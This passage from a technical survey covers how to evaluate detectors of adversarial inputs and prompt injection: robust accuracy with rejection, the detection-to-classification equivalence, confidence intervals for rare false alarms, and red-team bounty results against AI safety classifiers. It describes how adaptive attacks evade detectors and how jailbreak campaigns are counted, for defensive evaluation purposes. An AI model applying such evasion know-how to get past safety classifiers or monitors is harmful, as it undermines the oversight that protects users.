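Lowering the threshold slightly improves the result under attack but makes the system as a whole much worse. A reader who saw only the third column would choose the last row.

The table also covers only an attack that ignored the detector. When the attack also tried to lower the detector's score, the system at 5% FPR stayed safe on only 21% to 23% of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack, depending on the attack's settings. The classifier's clean accuracy was 92.49%, so under the strongest setting, robust accuracy with detection was at most about 19% over all images.

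### A bound from published rates

Many papers publish a false positive rate, a miss rate (FNR) and the classifier's clean error, but not the combined score. An input can fail in three ways: the detector flags the clean version, the classifier mislabels the clean version, or an altered version gets past the detector with a wrong label. The share of inputs that fail can't be larger than the three shares added together:

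robust risk with detection ≤ FPR + FNR + clean error.

Tramèr applies this to a CIFAR-10 detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021. The detector had an FPR of up to 20% and missed up to 19% of attacks with an ℓ2 norm of at most 4. The classifier mislabelled 5% of clean images. These three error rates add up to 44%, so robust accuracy with detection should be at least 56%.

This bound is pessimistic because it can count an image more than once. If the classifier mislabels a clean image and the detector flags it, that image appears in both the clean error and the FPR. The FNR also includes missed attacks that didn't fool the classifier. With the greatest possible overlap, only the 20% of clean images that the detector flags would fail, and the score would be 80%. The published rates are therefore consistent with anything from 56% to 80%. A developer can remove the uncertainty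 by recording every outcome for each image and counting each failed image once.

The bound holds only if the FNR comes from the worst allowed attack on each input. If a better attack raised the FNR from 19% to 75%, the three rates would add up to 100% and the bound would guarantee nothing. Averaging the FNR over several attacks isn't enough, since each may get past the detector on different images. Papers that report only an AUROC give no usable bound.

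### From detection at ε to classification at ε/2

Tramèr also proved that anyone with a robust detector could use it to build a robust classifier for changes half as large. Start with a system that can reject inputs, and use it to build a classifier that must always give a label. When an input z arrives, the new classifier follows three steps:

1. Run the original system on z. If it gives a label, use that label.
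2. If it rejects z, search for any input within ε/2 of z that it accepts, and use the label it gives to that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose the original system is safe on an input x at distance ε, and an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to produce z.

If the original system labels z, that label is correct, because z is well within ε of x and the system is safe there.

If the system rejects z, the search will always find an input that the system accepts, because x itself is accepted and is within ε/2 of z. The search may find a different input, but that input is at most ε/2 from z, and z is at most ε/2 from x, so the input is at most ε from x. Since the system accepts it, its label must be correct.

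The new classifier never has to guess for such an x, so its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the original system's robust accuracy with detection at ε. For example, if a system scores 90% at 8/255 with rejection, then a classifier exists that scores at least 90% at 4/255 without it. The argument resembles a standard result about error-correcting codes, which can correct about half as many errors as they can detect.

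The drawback is the size of the search in step 2. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a budget of 4/255 allows up to nine values for each, so there are up to 9³⁰⁷² images to try.

Conversely, one can build a detector from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector rejects an input if any other input within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose the classifier is robust on a clean input x, and an attacker moves x by up to ε to reach z. Some point between x and z is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels that point correctly, so if it mislabels z, the two labels differ and the detector rejects z.

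This construction rejects every clean input near a boundary between classes, so the system's clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. It also needs a halfway point, which always exists for pixel changes measured by length but not for an attack that replaces a single word.

Practical detectors can approximate the same idea. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses the classifier's margin, which is the gap between the top class's score and the next highest. If a clean input has a large margin, an attacker with a limited budget can't give it a large margin for a wrong class, so a small margin is a warning sign. But this guarantee depends on the clean version of the input, which a deployed detector doesn't have.

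### Checking published detectors against classifiers

Readers can use the equivalence to check a detector's claimed results before anyone has broken it. They can calculate the detector's robust accuracy with detection at ε and compare it with the best robust accuracy of ordinary classifiers at ε/2. If the detector's figure is far higher, either its developers have unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification or their evaluation is wrong.

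Tramèr argues that the implied classifier's high accuracy is surprising even if the classifier is too slow to build, because nobody knows how to use extra computing to make classifiers much more robust. The main obstacle seems to be data. On CIFAR-10, training against attacks can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but the robustness doesn't carry over fully to new ones. The implied classifier is surprising because it needs no additional training data. This judgement rests on current evidence, and a future discovery about slow classifiers could overturn it.

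Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, chosen partly because their results were easy to convert. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. The table shows five of the 14, by Ma and Liu, Lee and colleagues, Miller and colleagues, Raghuram and colleagues, and Roth and colleagues. All the results are for CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Budget ε | Robust accuracy with detection, implied by the paper | Best classifier at ε/2 |
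|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Liu, 2019 | 4/255 per pixel | at least 96% | 85% |
| Lee and colleagues, 2018 | 20/255 per pixel | at least 81% | 59% |
| Miller and colleagues, 2019 | ℓ2 length 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues, 2021 | ℓ2 length 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Roth and colleagues, 2019 | 8/255 per pixel | at least 66% | 79% |

The detector by Roth and colleagues is one of the two that passed. Passing shows only that a detector's claimed results are no more surprising than those classifiers have already achieved, not that the detector works.

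Raghuram and colleagues also tested their detector on handwritten digits, with an ℓ2 budget of 8.9. That is much more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of a different class, so an attacker could usually substitute another genuine digit. If the system accepts both digits and labels them correctly, the attack on the original digit succeeds, yet the published rates imply a score of at least 74%.

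Such results usually occur because the developers tested only attacks that ignored the detector, the same weakness that Carlini and Wagner exposed in ten detectors in 2017. Later tests by Kaul and colleagues also cast doubt on one claim in the table. Their version of the detector by Lee and colleagues caught only 50.6% of AutoAttack images at a budget of at most 8/255. A system that fails at 8/255 also fails at 20/255, because the larger budget allows all the same changes. If most of the missed images fooled the classifier, as they usually do with an ordinary network, the implied score of 81% can't be right for that version. The original detector may have used different settings.

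Certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, closely match the equivalence. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. At double those budgets, the classifier reached 33% and the detector 32%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone with unlimited computing power could certify any robust classifier by trying every allowed change to the input.

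The check also requires a true measure of distance, because the proof adds two changes of size ε/2 and concludes that their combined size is at most ε. This doesn't hold for sticker attacks, whose size is usually the area of one connected patch, because two small patches in opposite corners don't make one larger patch. Many attacks on malware detectors and language models have no natural distance at all, since the attacker may make any edit that leaves the program working or may write any text. Robust accuracy with detection is still a sensible measure for these systems, but the check can't be used on them.

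Researchers have mostly used the equivalence to question claims, but it can also help in designing defences. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines rejection with transduction, in which the system uses all the unlabelled test inputs to choose a classifier. It reports 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier at the same budget. That comparison favours the combined system, because only that system may reject altered images. The equivalence suggests comparing it instead with a classifier at 4/255, where the best result in Tramèr's paper was 79%. This comparison is also only a guide, since the proof assumes a system that doesn't change with the test inputs.

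### When rejecting an input has a cost

Robust accuracy with detection does not penalize a system for rejecting an altered input, however small the change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that rejection can have serious drawbacks. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, for example, a person may have to take over. They argue that a system should classify barely changed inputs correctly, and that rejection is more acceptable when a change is large enough to make the right label hard to recover.

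The main example is CCAT, a defence that rejects inputs when the classifier's confidence is low. On handwritten digits, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean images, and its robust accuracy with detection was 75.5% against attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.4. But an attacker could make it reject 99.3% of the test images with changes of 0.02 or less, a twentieth of that budget, which would make the service nearly unusable. Neither the rejection rate on clean images nor the robust accuracy with detection measures this weakness.

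Chen and colleagues propose a measure with an adjustable parameter, α, between 0 and 1. An input counts as safe if the system labels it correctly after every change up to α × ε, and either labels it correctly or rejects it after every larger change up to ε. With α = 0, the measure is robust accuracy with detection. With α = 1, every rejection is an error, as in ordinary robust accuracy. Plotting the score for all values of α shows how much a defence depends on rejecting small changes.

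The table compares CCAT with CPR, the paper's own defence, which approximates the converse construction. CPR runs a short PGD attack on each incoming image and rejects the image if its label changes. The digit results use a budget of 0.3 and the CIFAR-10 results a budget of 8/255, with attacks adapted to each defence.

| Test and defence | α = 0 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
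| Digits, CCAT | 83.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Digits, CPR | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.0% | at most 12.3% |
| CIFAR-10, CCAT | 27.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CPR | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | at most 45.9% |

CCAT's score collapses as soon as rejecting a slightly perturbed image counts as an error, while CPR's hardly changes. CPR still relies heavily on rejection when perturbations are larger. On the digits, an attacker using the full perturbation budget can make it reject or mislabel at least 87.7% of images.

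An owner who can set a penalty for rejection can reduce the curve to a single number. One option is a penalty of (1 − r/ε)² for rejecting an image that an attacker has changed by r, which falls from 1 for a clean image to 0 at the full budget ε. A wrong label always has a penalty of 1. The "total robust loss" is the worst penalty an attacker can cause on each image, averaged over all images. On the digits, this loss is 0.133 for CPR and 0.075 for a simpler defence that rejects low-confidence images. If the penalty for rejection is instead 1 for changes up to a tenth of the budget and 0 beyond that, the ranking reverses, with a loss of 0.040 for CPR and 0.061 for the simpler defence.

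The objection is strongest for systems whose inputs often change slightly without any attacker, as camera images do. A developer can test how a detector handles such changes by adding random noise to clean images. In *A Few Large Shifts*, a detector with a threshold set for a 5% FPR flagged 4.5% of images with noise of 8/255, but 17.5% of images with noise of 32/255. This test doesn't show what an attacker could force, so it complements the curve but can't replace it.

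The objection matters much less when the altered input has no legitimate use. If an email contains a planted instruction to steal data, the owner wants the system to reject it, even if the instruction is only one line long. Setting α to 0 suits that case, but the owner still needs to know how often an outsider can block harmless work.

### An end-to-end accuracy of 94%

Kaul and colleagues report an "end-to-end accuracy" for their detector. They take 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images and count the clean images that the detector accepts and the classifier labels correctly, plus the attacked images that the detector flags. If c is the share of clean images handled correctly,

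end-to-end accuracy = (c + TPR) / 2.

This average includes false alarms and clean errors, which makes it more informative than a TPR alone. But a system that rejects everything scores 50%, which is more than an ordinary classifier with no detector, since that scores half its clean accuracy, or about 46%. Correctly labelling an attacked image also adds nothing to the score. The current RobustBench leader on CIFAR-10, which has no detector, would score only 46.8% despite its robust accuracy of 73.71%.

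End-to-end accuracy can still provide a bound. The share of images that fail is at most the share of clean failures plus the share of missed attacks, which is (1 − c) + (1 − TPR). If the attack was the worst one allowed, then

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 2 × end-to-end accuracy − 1.

Against AutoAttack at 8/255, the end-to-end accuracy was 94.1% and the TPR was 96.6%. The system therefore handled 91.6% of clean images correctly, and its robust accuracy with detection was between 88.2% and 91.6% for that attack.

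The same arithmetic can expose inconsistent results. For 12 of the paper's 13 main attacks, the published figures imply that the system handled 90% to 95% of clean images correctly. For Gaussian blur, they imply only 73.4%, yet that attack's detection accuracy and TPR imply that the detector flagged fewer than 2% of clean images. At least one of the blur figures is probably wrong or from a different run.

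The 13 attacks included changes of up to 12/255 per pixel, patches covering up to a quarter of the image, and rotations of up to 30 degrees. The attacks were fixed and not designed to evade the detector, so the end-to-end figures can't establish worst-case robustness. The ε/2 check applies only to attacks with a per-pixel budget.

If AutoAttack had been the worst case at 8/255, the result would imply a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 88% at 4/255. That would be well above the 2021 record of 79%, which is now out of date. The current RobustBench leader scores 73.71% at 8/255 and 93.68% on clean images, so its accuracy at 4/255 lies between the two and could be close to 88%. However, the leader is a far larger network than the ResNet-18 that Kaul and colleagues used, and its developers trained it with 300 million extra synthetic images. Matching it by adding a detector to a small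 network would still be remarkable. The check is a reason for caution but doesn't refute the claim.

The paper's own adaptive tests give stronger evidence. The detector rounds each pixel value up or down to a prime number according to a secret string of bits, then compares the image's position among other images before and after rounding. Kaul and colleagues attacked it knowing its full design and different amounts of the secret string.

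| Share of the secret that the attacker knows | Detection rate on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86.7% |
| 25% | 81.2% |
| 50% | 76.2% |
| 75% | 65.3% |
| 100% | 55.2% |

The paper describes the last result as near chance, which suggests that the "detection rate" is overall accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, where guessing would score 50%. If so, and if the FPR stayed near 1%, the detector caught only about 11% of attacks once the attacker knew the whole secret.

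Changes that get past the detector therefore exist, and the secret makes them harder to find. Robust accuracy with detection covers every allowed change, whether or not an attacker can find it, so the 88% score isn't a valid worst-case figure. The detector could still be useful if attackers can't work out the secret. To test this, an evaluator could let an attacker query the live detector, try to recover the bits and then attack again. The evaluator should also report the combined score for that attack, because a detection rate doesn't show how many of the missed images fooled the classifier.

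## How many tests a low rate needs

Horizon-Labs, the detector that did best on agents' tool outputs, raised no false alarms on the 339 benign outputs replayed from AgentDojo, so its measured FPR is 0%. But a detector with a true FPR of 0.5% would have an 18% chance of raising none on 339 independent outputs. A low measured rate is useful only when reported with the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced it.

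### Intervals for a rate near zero

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated tests, would include the true rate 95% of the time. Most textbooks give this formula for a measured rate p̂ from n inputs:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The formula assumes that measured rates vary around the true rate in a symmetrical bell curve, which is roughly right when there are many events and many non-events. The curve is lopsided near zero because a count can't be negative. If there are no events, p̂ is 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

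A few events aren't enough to fix this. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives an example with a true rate of 0.5%. With 591 inputs, the formula's "95%" interval includes the true rate 94.5% of the time, but with 592 inputs this falls to 79.2%, because the interval from a test with exactly one event now ends just below 0.5%. About a fifth of all tests at this rate have one event or none, and their intervals miss the true rate.

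*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against formulas based on the central limit theorem for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred examples, because the error bars are usually much too small. For rare events even that threshold is too low, as the case of 592 inputs shows, because the number of events matters more than the number of inputs.

The Wilson interval is a better choice. It includes every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, with the standard error calculated from p instead of p̂. For zero events, its upper limit is 3.84/(n + 3.84), which is always above zero. The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, uses the binomial probabilities directly. It includes the true rate at least 95% of the time, but is often wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval for small samples and a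 close relative for larger ones, but they note that the Wilson interval's coverage drops sharply for some true rates very close to zero. That is a reason to use the wider Clopper–Pearson interval when making a safety claim about a very low rate.

### When nothing happens in n trials

The upper limit for a test with no events is easy to derive. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no events in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

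(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who operated on more than 30 patients and reported no complications.

The rule of three gives a one-sided limit, with the whole 5% risk of error on one side, so two-sided intervals have higher upper limits. *NetInjectBench* (2026), which tests injection attacks on agents that manage computer networks, found no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios when a policy check screened the agent's actions. It reports an upper limit of 1.58% from Wilson's two-sided interval, while the rule of three gives 1.25%.

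| Test with no events | Trials | Textbook formula | Rule of three | Wilson, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms by Horizon-Labs on AgentDojo outputs | 339 | 0% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Unsafe actions by the network agent | 240 | 0% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Compromises of a web agent | 60 | 0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |

The last row shows how little a short test of a web-agent defence can establish. The retrained page detector that Zhang and colleagues tested had a compromise rate of zero, but zero compromises in 60 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 5%. With 540 runs, the number they used for each of their main results, the upper limit would be about 0.6% if the runs were independent.

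The same arithmetic gives the number of tests needed to catch a problem. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a model with a harmful response rate of 0.1% has a 59.4% chance of passing all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, or about 30,000 if the harmful response rate is 0.01%.

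A clean result can also help distinguish between two possible harm rates. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of a clean run on 520 prompts, and a model with a rate of 0.05% has a 77% chance. Someone who started with even odds on the two rates should still put the chance of the higher one at about 44% after a clean run. If the choice were between 1% and 0.5%, the same result would lower that chance to about 7%. Kaur therefore defends ordinary benchmarks for common harms, but argues that no practical number of fixed prompts is enough for very rare ones.

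For rare harms, an attack that better separates unsafe models from acceptable ones can help when adding prompts can't. Suppose an attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 prompts in the 0.1% example. These two success rates are illustrative, and testers seldom know the real ones. Measuring the first requires a trial on a model already known to be unsafe. The second is harder to measure because someone has to decide which models count as acceptable.

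### Measuring an FPR of 0.05%

Showing that a rate is below some limit takes far fewer inputs than measuring it. By the rule of three, if a detector raises no false alarms on 6,000 benign inputs, its FPR is below 0.05% with 95% confidence. But a detector with a true FPR of 0.04% would have only a 9% chance of passing this test.

To measure the rate, the tester needs enough false alarms to count. When alarms are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. If the tester expects A alarms, then

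relative standard error = √A / A = 1/√A.

A relative standard error of 10% requires 100 false alarms. At an FPR of 0.05%, that takes 100 / 0.0005 = 200,000 benign inputs.

| Relative standard error | False alarms needed | Benign inputs needed at an FPR of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 8,000 |
| 20% | 25 | 50,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 200,000 |
| 5% | 400 | 800,000 |

Even with 100 alarms in 200,000 inputs, the 95% interval runs from about 0.041% to 0.061%. Halving its width would take four times as many inputs.

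Few teams can label 200,000 inputs by hand, but a deployed system may receive that many in an hour. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's safety classifiers on a month of real traffic and found a flag rate of 0.05%. A million queries at that rate produce 500 flags, which gives the flag rate a relative standard error of about 4.5%. However, the flag rate normally sets only an upper limit on the FPR.

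To estimate the FPR, reviewers need to label only a sample of the alarms. If they check 200 at random and find 180 false, the false share is 90% with a standard error of about 2 points, and they know the FPR to within about 5%. If only 20 of the 200 are false, the relative error is about 21%, and reducing it to 10% would take about 900 labelled alarms.

Random checks of unflagged traffic are much less informative about missed attacks. If a system receives 1,000,000 inputs a day and a random sample of 1,000 unflagged inputs contains no attacks, the system could still be missing almost 3,000 attacks a day, by the rule of three.

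### Inputs that share a task, a template or a tester

All these formulas assume independent trials. But the 339 AgentDojo outputs came from only 97 tasks, and outputs from the same task may share names, formats and subjects, so a detector that flags one may be more likely to flag the others.

The usual correction is the design effect. If each group has m members and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, then

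effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

With 3.5 outputs per task and a correlation ρ of 0.1 between outputs from the same task, the 339 outputs are worth about 271 independent ones, and the upper limit on the false positive rate for Horizon-Labs rises from 0.9% to 1.1%. If outputs from the same task always gave the same result, the effective sample size would be 97, the number of tasks, and the limit would be 3.1%. The tester can't estimate ρ from a test with no false alarms, so they have to assume a value or estimate it from a detector that raised some.

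Larger groups reduce the effective sample size more. In Kaur's example, 25 prompts are written from each template, and with the same ρ of 0.1, 520 prompts give only as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends publishing two intervals, an exact one for the actual counts and one from a statistical model that includes the grouping.

Evaluators can also easily count one unit in the numerator and another in the denominator. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur discusses, reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The model had answered each prompt five times, for 1,640 responses, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Dividing 4 by 1,640 would be wrong, because one prompt can produce several harmful responses. The rate of 4 in 328 is valid for prompts, with an interval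 of 0.33% to 3.09%.

Repeated runs of an attack cause a similar problem. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) recommends running each attack many times and reporting its success rate, because a language model's answers vary. This measures each attack's success rate more precisely but adds no new attacks. Suppose half of 100 attacks always work and half never do. Running each one ten times produces 1,000 results, but the standard error of the overall success rate for attacks of this kind is still 5 percentage points, not the 1.6 that 1,000 independent results would give.

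If some attacks get more runs than others, the average also depends on how the tester combines the results. Suppose one attack succeeds on 50 of 100 runs and another fails on all 10 of its runs. The ASR is 45% if the tester pools the runs and 25% if each attack counts equally. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, defines these two averages separately.

For adaptive attacks the whole campaign is one trial, as both Kaur and *Cortex* point out. An expert who sends a hundred prompts and bases each on the last reply has made one attempt to break the system. Another trial means a fresh start by someone else, or with a different random seed, and nothing carried over. If ten such campaigns all fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance that the next one succeeds is 26%, however many prompts each involved. (The rule of three would give 30%, because it is only an approximation at such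 small numbers.)

### Resampling whole tasks

The bootstrap handles grouping without a value for ρ. It treats the test set as a stand-in for all the tasks the tester might have drawn:

1. Draw 97 tasks at random from the 97, allowing repeats.
2. Keep every output of each task drawn, and calculate the FPR.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

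ProtectAI v1 raised 12 false alarms on AgentDojo, each in a different task, for an FPR of 3.5%. If tasks have similar lengths, resampling them gives an interval of roughly 2% to 6%. If all 12 false alarms had come from three tasks, the FPR would be the same, but the interval would run from 0% to about 8%, because some resamples would include none of those tasks and others would include several copies of them.

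*Passing the Test You Trained On* resamples by task to get intervals for the share of tasks blocked, which are 60% to 78% for ProtectAI v2 and 51% to 70% for PIGuard. The intervals overlap, so the test gives only weak grounds for ranking the two. *PACE* (2026), which tests a defence for tool-using agents, resamples complete agent runs, or whole tasks when several attacks share the same task.

The bootstrap fails when there are no events. Every resample of Horizon-Labs's results has an FPR of 0%, so the interval has zero width. *Cortex* warns that such an interval is not evidence of certainty. The tester should instead apply the rule of three to the number of tasks.

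A test set can also contain unnoticed duplicates. In Liu's study, a Llama model acting as a detector caught 55.3% of AgentDojo attacks at an FPR of 1%, with an interval of 26.6% to 75.2%. Liu attributes the width to a few benign outputs with high scores, which make the threshold unstable. The set has 585 benign outputs, but the published counts imply that these are 195 distinct outputs, each repeated for three attack wordings. An FPR of 1% allows five false alarms in 585, so the detector can wrongly flag only one distinct output, because two would produce six false alarms. The detection rate therefore depends on one or two benign outputs. Even this wide interval is probably too narrow, since Liu resampled the copies as if they were separate.

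### Comparing two detectors on the same inputs

Two detectors tested on the same inputs will often make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes don't show which detector is better, so a paired comparison uses only the inputs on which the two give different results.

Suppose detector A flags 60 of 10,000 benign inputs and detector B flags 40, and 35 inputs are flagged by both. A alone flags 25 and B alone flags 5. If the detectors had equal FPRs, each of these 30 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would be about 0.03%. This is strong evidence that B has the lower FPR. If the detectors had no false alarms in common, the split would be 60 to 40, and the chance of one at least that uneven would be about 6%. The measured FPRs are 0.6% for A and 0.4% for B in both cases, so a reader can't tell how strong the evidence is unless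 the tester also publishes the number of disagreements.

*NetInjectBench* uses McNemar's test to compare its policy check with a defence in which a language model reviews the agent's plans. In 24 scenarios, the agent took an unsafe action under the reviewing model but not under the policy check, and the reverse never happened. The result is convincing for those scenarios, but it can't show how either defence would perform against an attacker who adapted to it.

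*PACE* also specifies McNemar's test, run on identical cases with identical model settings. It adds Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study makes several comparisons, because one of them is likely to look impressive by luck. McNemar's test assumes that the inputs are independent. If they are grouped by task, the tester can resample whole tasks and calculate the difference between the detectors each time.

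### One vulnerability in 198,000 queries against 13 in 695,000

Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack four versions of Anthropic's classifiers, which guard its language models against requests about weapons. They counted a high-risk vulnerability each time an attack got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The rates below are per thousand queries, and the intervals and p-values are calculated from the published counts.

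| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate | 95% interval | p-value against the last-generation system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 | – |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.25 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.11 |
| Production-grade | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.15 |

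The intervals are exact Poisson intervals. For a count of 1, the 95% limits on the expected count are 0.025 and 5.57, and dividing these by 198 gives the interval in the last row.

The measured rate for the production-grade system is about a quarter of the last-generation system's. To test whether that could be luck, suppose the two systems are equally hard to break. The testers found 14 vulnerabilities in both together, and 22.2% of the queries went to the production-grade system, so each vulnerability had a 22.2% chance of turning up there. The chance that at most one of the 14 did so is

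0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 0.15.

If the newer system were no better, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 15% of the time (a one-sided p-value of about 0.15). This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the counts aren't strong enough evidence of an improvement.

They don't show that the systems are equal, either. Under the same assumptions, the 95% interval for the newer system's rate runs from less than 1% to 180% of the older system's rate. The main problem is the small number of queries. At the same rate, 695,000 queries would have produced three or four vulnerabilities, and the p-value would have been between about 0.01 and 0.03.

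The evidence is weaker than a p-value of 0.15 suggests, because most queries are steps in a longer attempt and one tester may find several related vulnerabilities. If the 13 came from only five separate discoveries, counting discoveries instead would give a p-value of about 0.60.

The rules and the guarded language model also changed between the campaigns. For the two later systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones to practise on, along with the grading criteria. That probably helped the testers, which would make the low rate more impressive. But Anthropic also reduced the rewards for attacks that answered only some of the questions, which may have led testers to report fewer of them. Queries no longer used up credits, so testers may have sent more of them for each idea.

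Even the number of queries depends partly on the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes. This rule would also exclude a tester who rarely triggered the classifier, and a less sensitive classifier might lead to more testers being excluded. No significance test can correct for this. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity, and here the questions, incentives and counting methods all differed.

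A fairer trial would randomly assign testers to the two systems, give both groups the same questions, rewards and hours, and count how many testers break each system. If 40% of testers could break one system and 10% the other, about 30 testers per system would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Errors that more tests don't remove

A larger sample narrows the confidence interval around the measured success rate but doesn't correct the grader's errors. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automatic evaluators on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. People judged the attack successful in 4.2% of one model's responses and 5.0% of the other's. The evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and both extremes fall outside the Wilson intervals around the human figures.

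A grader can also get the total roughly right while misjudging many individual responses. OpenAI's moderation tool counted 58 successes where people counted 48, but it missed 35 of those 48 and counted 45 that people did not. For an evaluator that scores responses from 1 to 5, raising the cutoff from 3 to 5 reduced the measured success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

*When Scanners Lie* (2026) proposes adding a margin for such errors, equal to the share of responses that the evaluator misjudges for each type of attack. An evaluator with 95% accuracy would have a margin of 5 percentage points on either side. This margin covers the worst case if the accuracy figure applies to the responses being graded, because the errors can't shift the rate by more than their total share. For a true rate of 1%, the margin is far too wide to be useful, so people would have to check the responses themselves.

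Most of these calculations need only counts that the tester already has. Kaur asks developers to publish the number of events, the number of trials and what counted as one trial, along with how many responses each prompt received and how strongly those responses were correlated. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator.

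## Comparing whole defences on robustness, false alarms and cost

Suppose a buyer has to choose between two detectors. Detector A has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%. Detector B has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 0.1%. A misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, so the buyer needs a rule for deciding which difference matters more.

### Rules for choosing when measures conflict

The buyer can compare robustness at a fixed FPR. A tester raises A's threshold until A also flags only 0.1% of benign inputs, then compares the two detectors' detection rates with and without an attack. The figures above don't show how A would perform at that setting, and A and B could even be the same detector at two thresholds. Fixing the FPR suits an owner with a firm limit on false alarms, because nobody has to estimate the damage from a missed attack. But the ranking may change at a different FPR, and the comparison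 leaves out computing cost.

Another rule is to discard any option that is worse than some other option on at least one measure and better on none. The options that remain form the Pareto frontier. The rule is hard to dispute because it needs no judgement about which measure matters most. But it often leaves several options, and it cannot discard either A or B. Each extra measure also gives a poor option another way to avoid being discarded.

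Weighing the errors by cost nearly always produces a single winner, but the buyer must estimate the base rate and the relative cost of the two kinds of error. The average cost per input is

expected cost = base rate × FNR × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × FPR × cost of an alarm.

The table applies this to 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are attacks. The unit of cost is one false alarm. Before attackers adapt to the detectors, A misses 100 attacks and raises 19,980 false alarms, while B misses 400 and raises 999. In the last row, attackers have adapted and cut the TPR to 30% for A and 50% for B.

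| Situation | Cost with A | Cost with B | Cost with no detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 200 alarms | 39,980 | 80,999 | 200,000 |
| A miss costs 20 alarms | 21,980 | 8,999 | 20,000 |
| A miss costs 200 alarms, after the attack | 159,980 | 100,999 | 200,000 |

Detector A is better in the first row and detector B in the other two. In the second row, A is worse than no detector, because its false alarms cost more than the attacks it stops would have.

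Many owners can't say exactly how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm, but a rough estimate may be enough. Before the attack, A has 300 fewer misses than B and 18,981 more false alarms. A is therefore the better choice if a miss is more than 18,981 / 300, or about 63, times as bad as a false alarm. An owner who is sure that a miss is worse than 1,000 false alarms can choose A without an exact figure.

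After the attack, B has both the higher TPR and the lower FPR, so it is better however misses are weighed against false alarms. But only some real attackers will adapt. If a miss is as bad as 200 false alarms, A remains the better choice as long as fewer than about 41% of hostile inputs use the attack.

### Why F1 picks the same detector every time

On a balanced test set with no adaptive attack, A has an F1 of 0.94 and B has 0.75. A ranks above B in all three rows of the table, because the F1 calculation doesn't include the harm from a miss, the real base rate or the attack.

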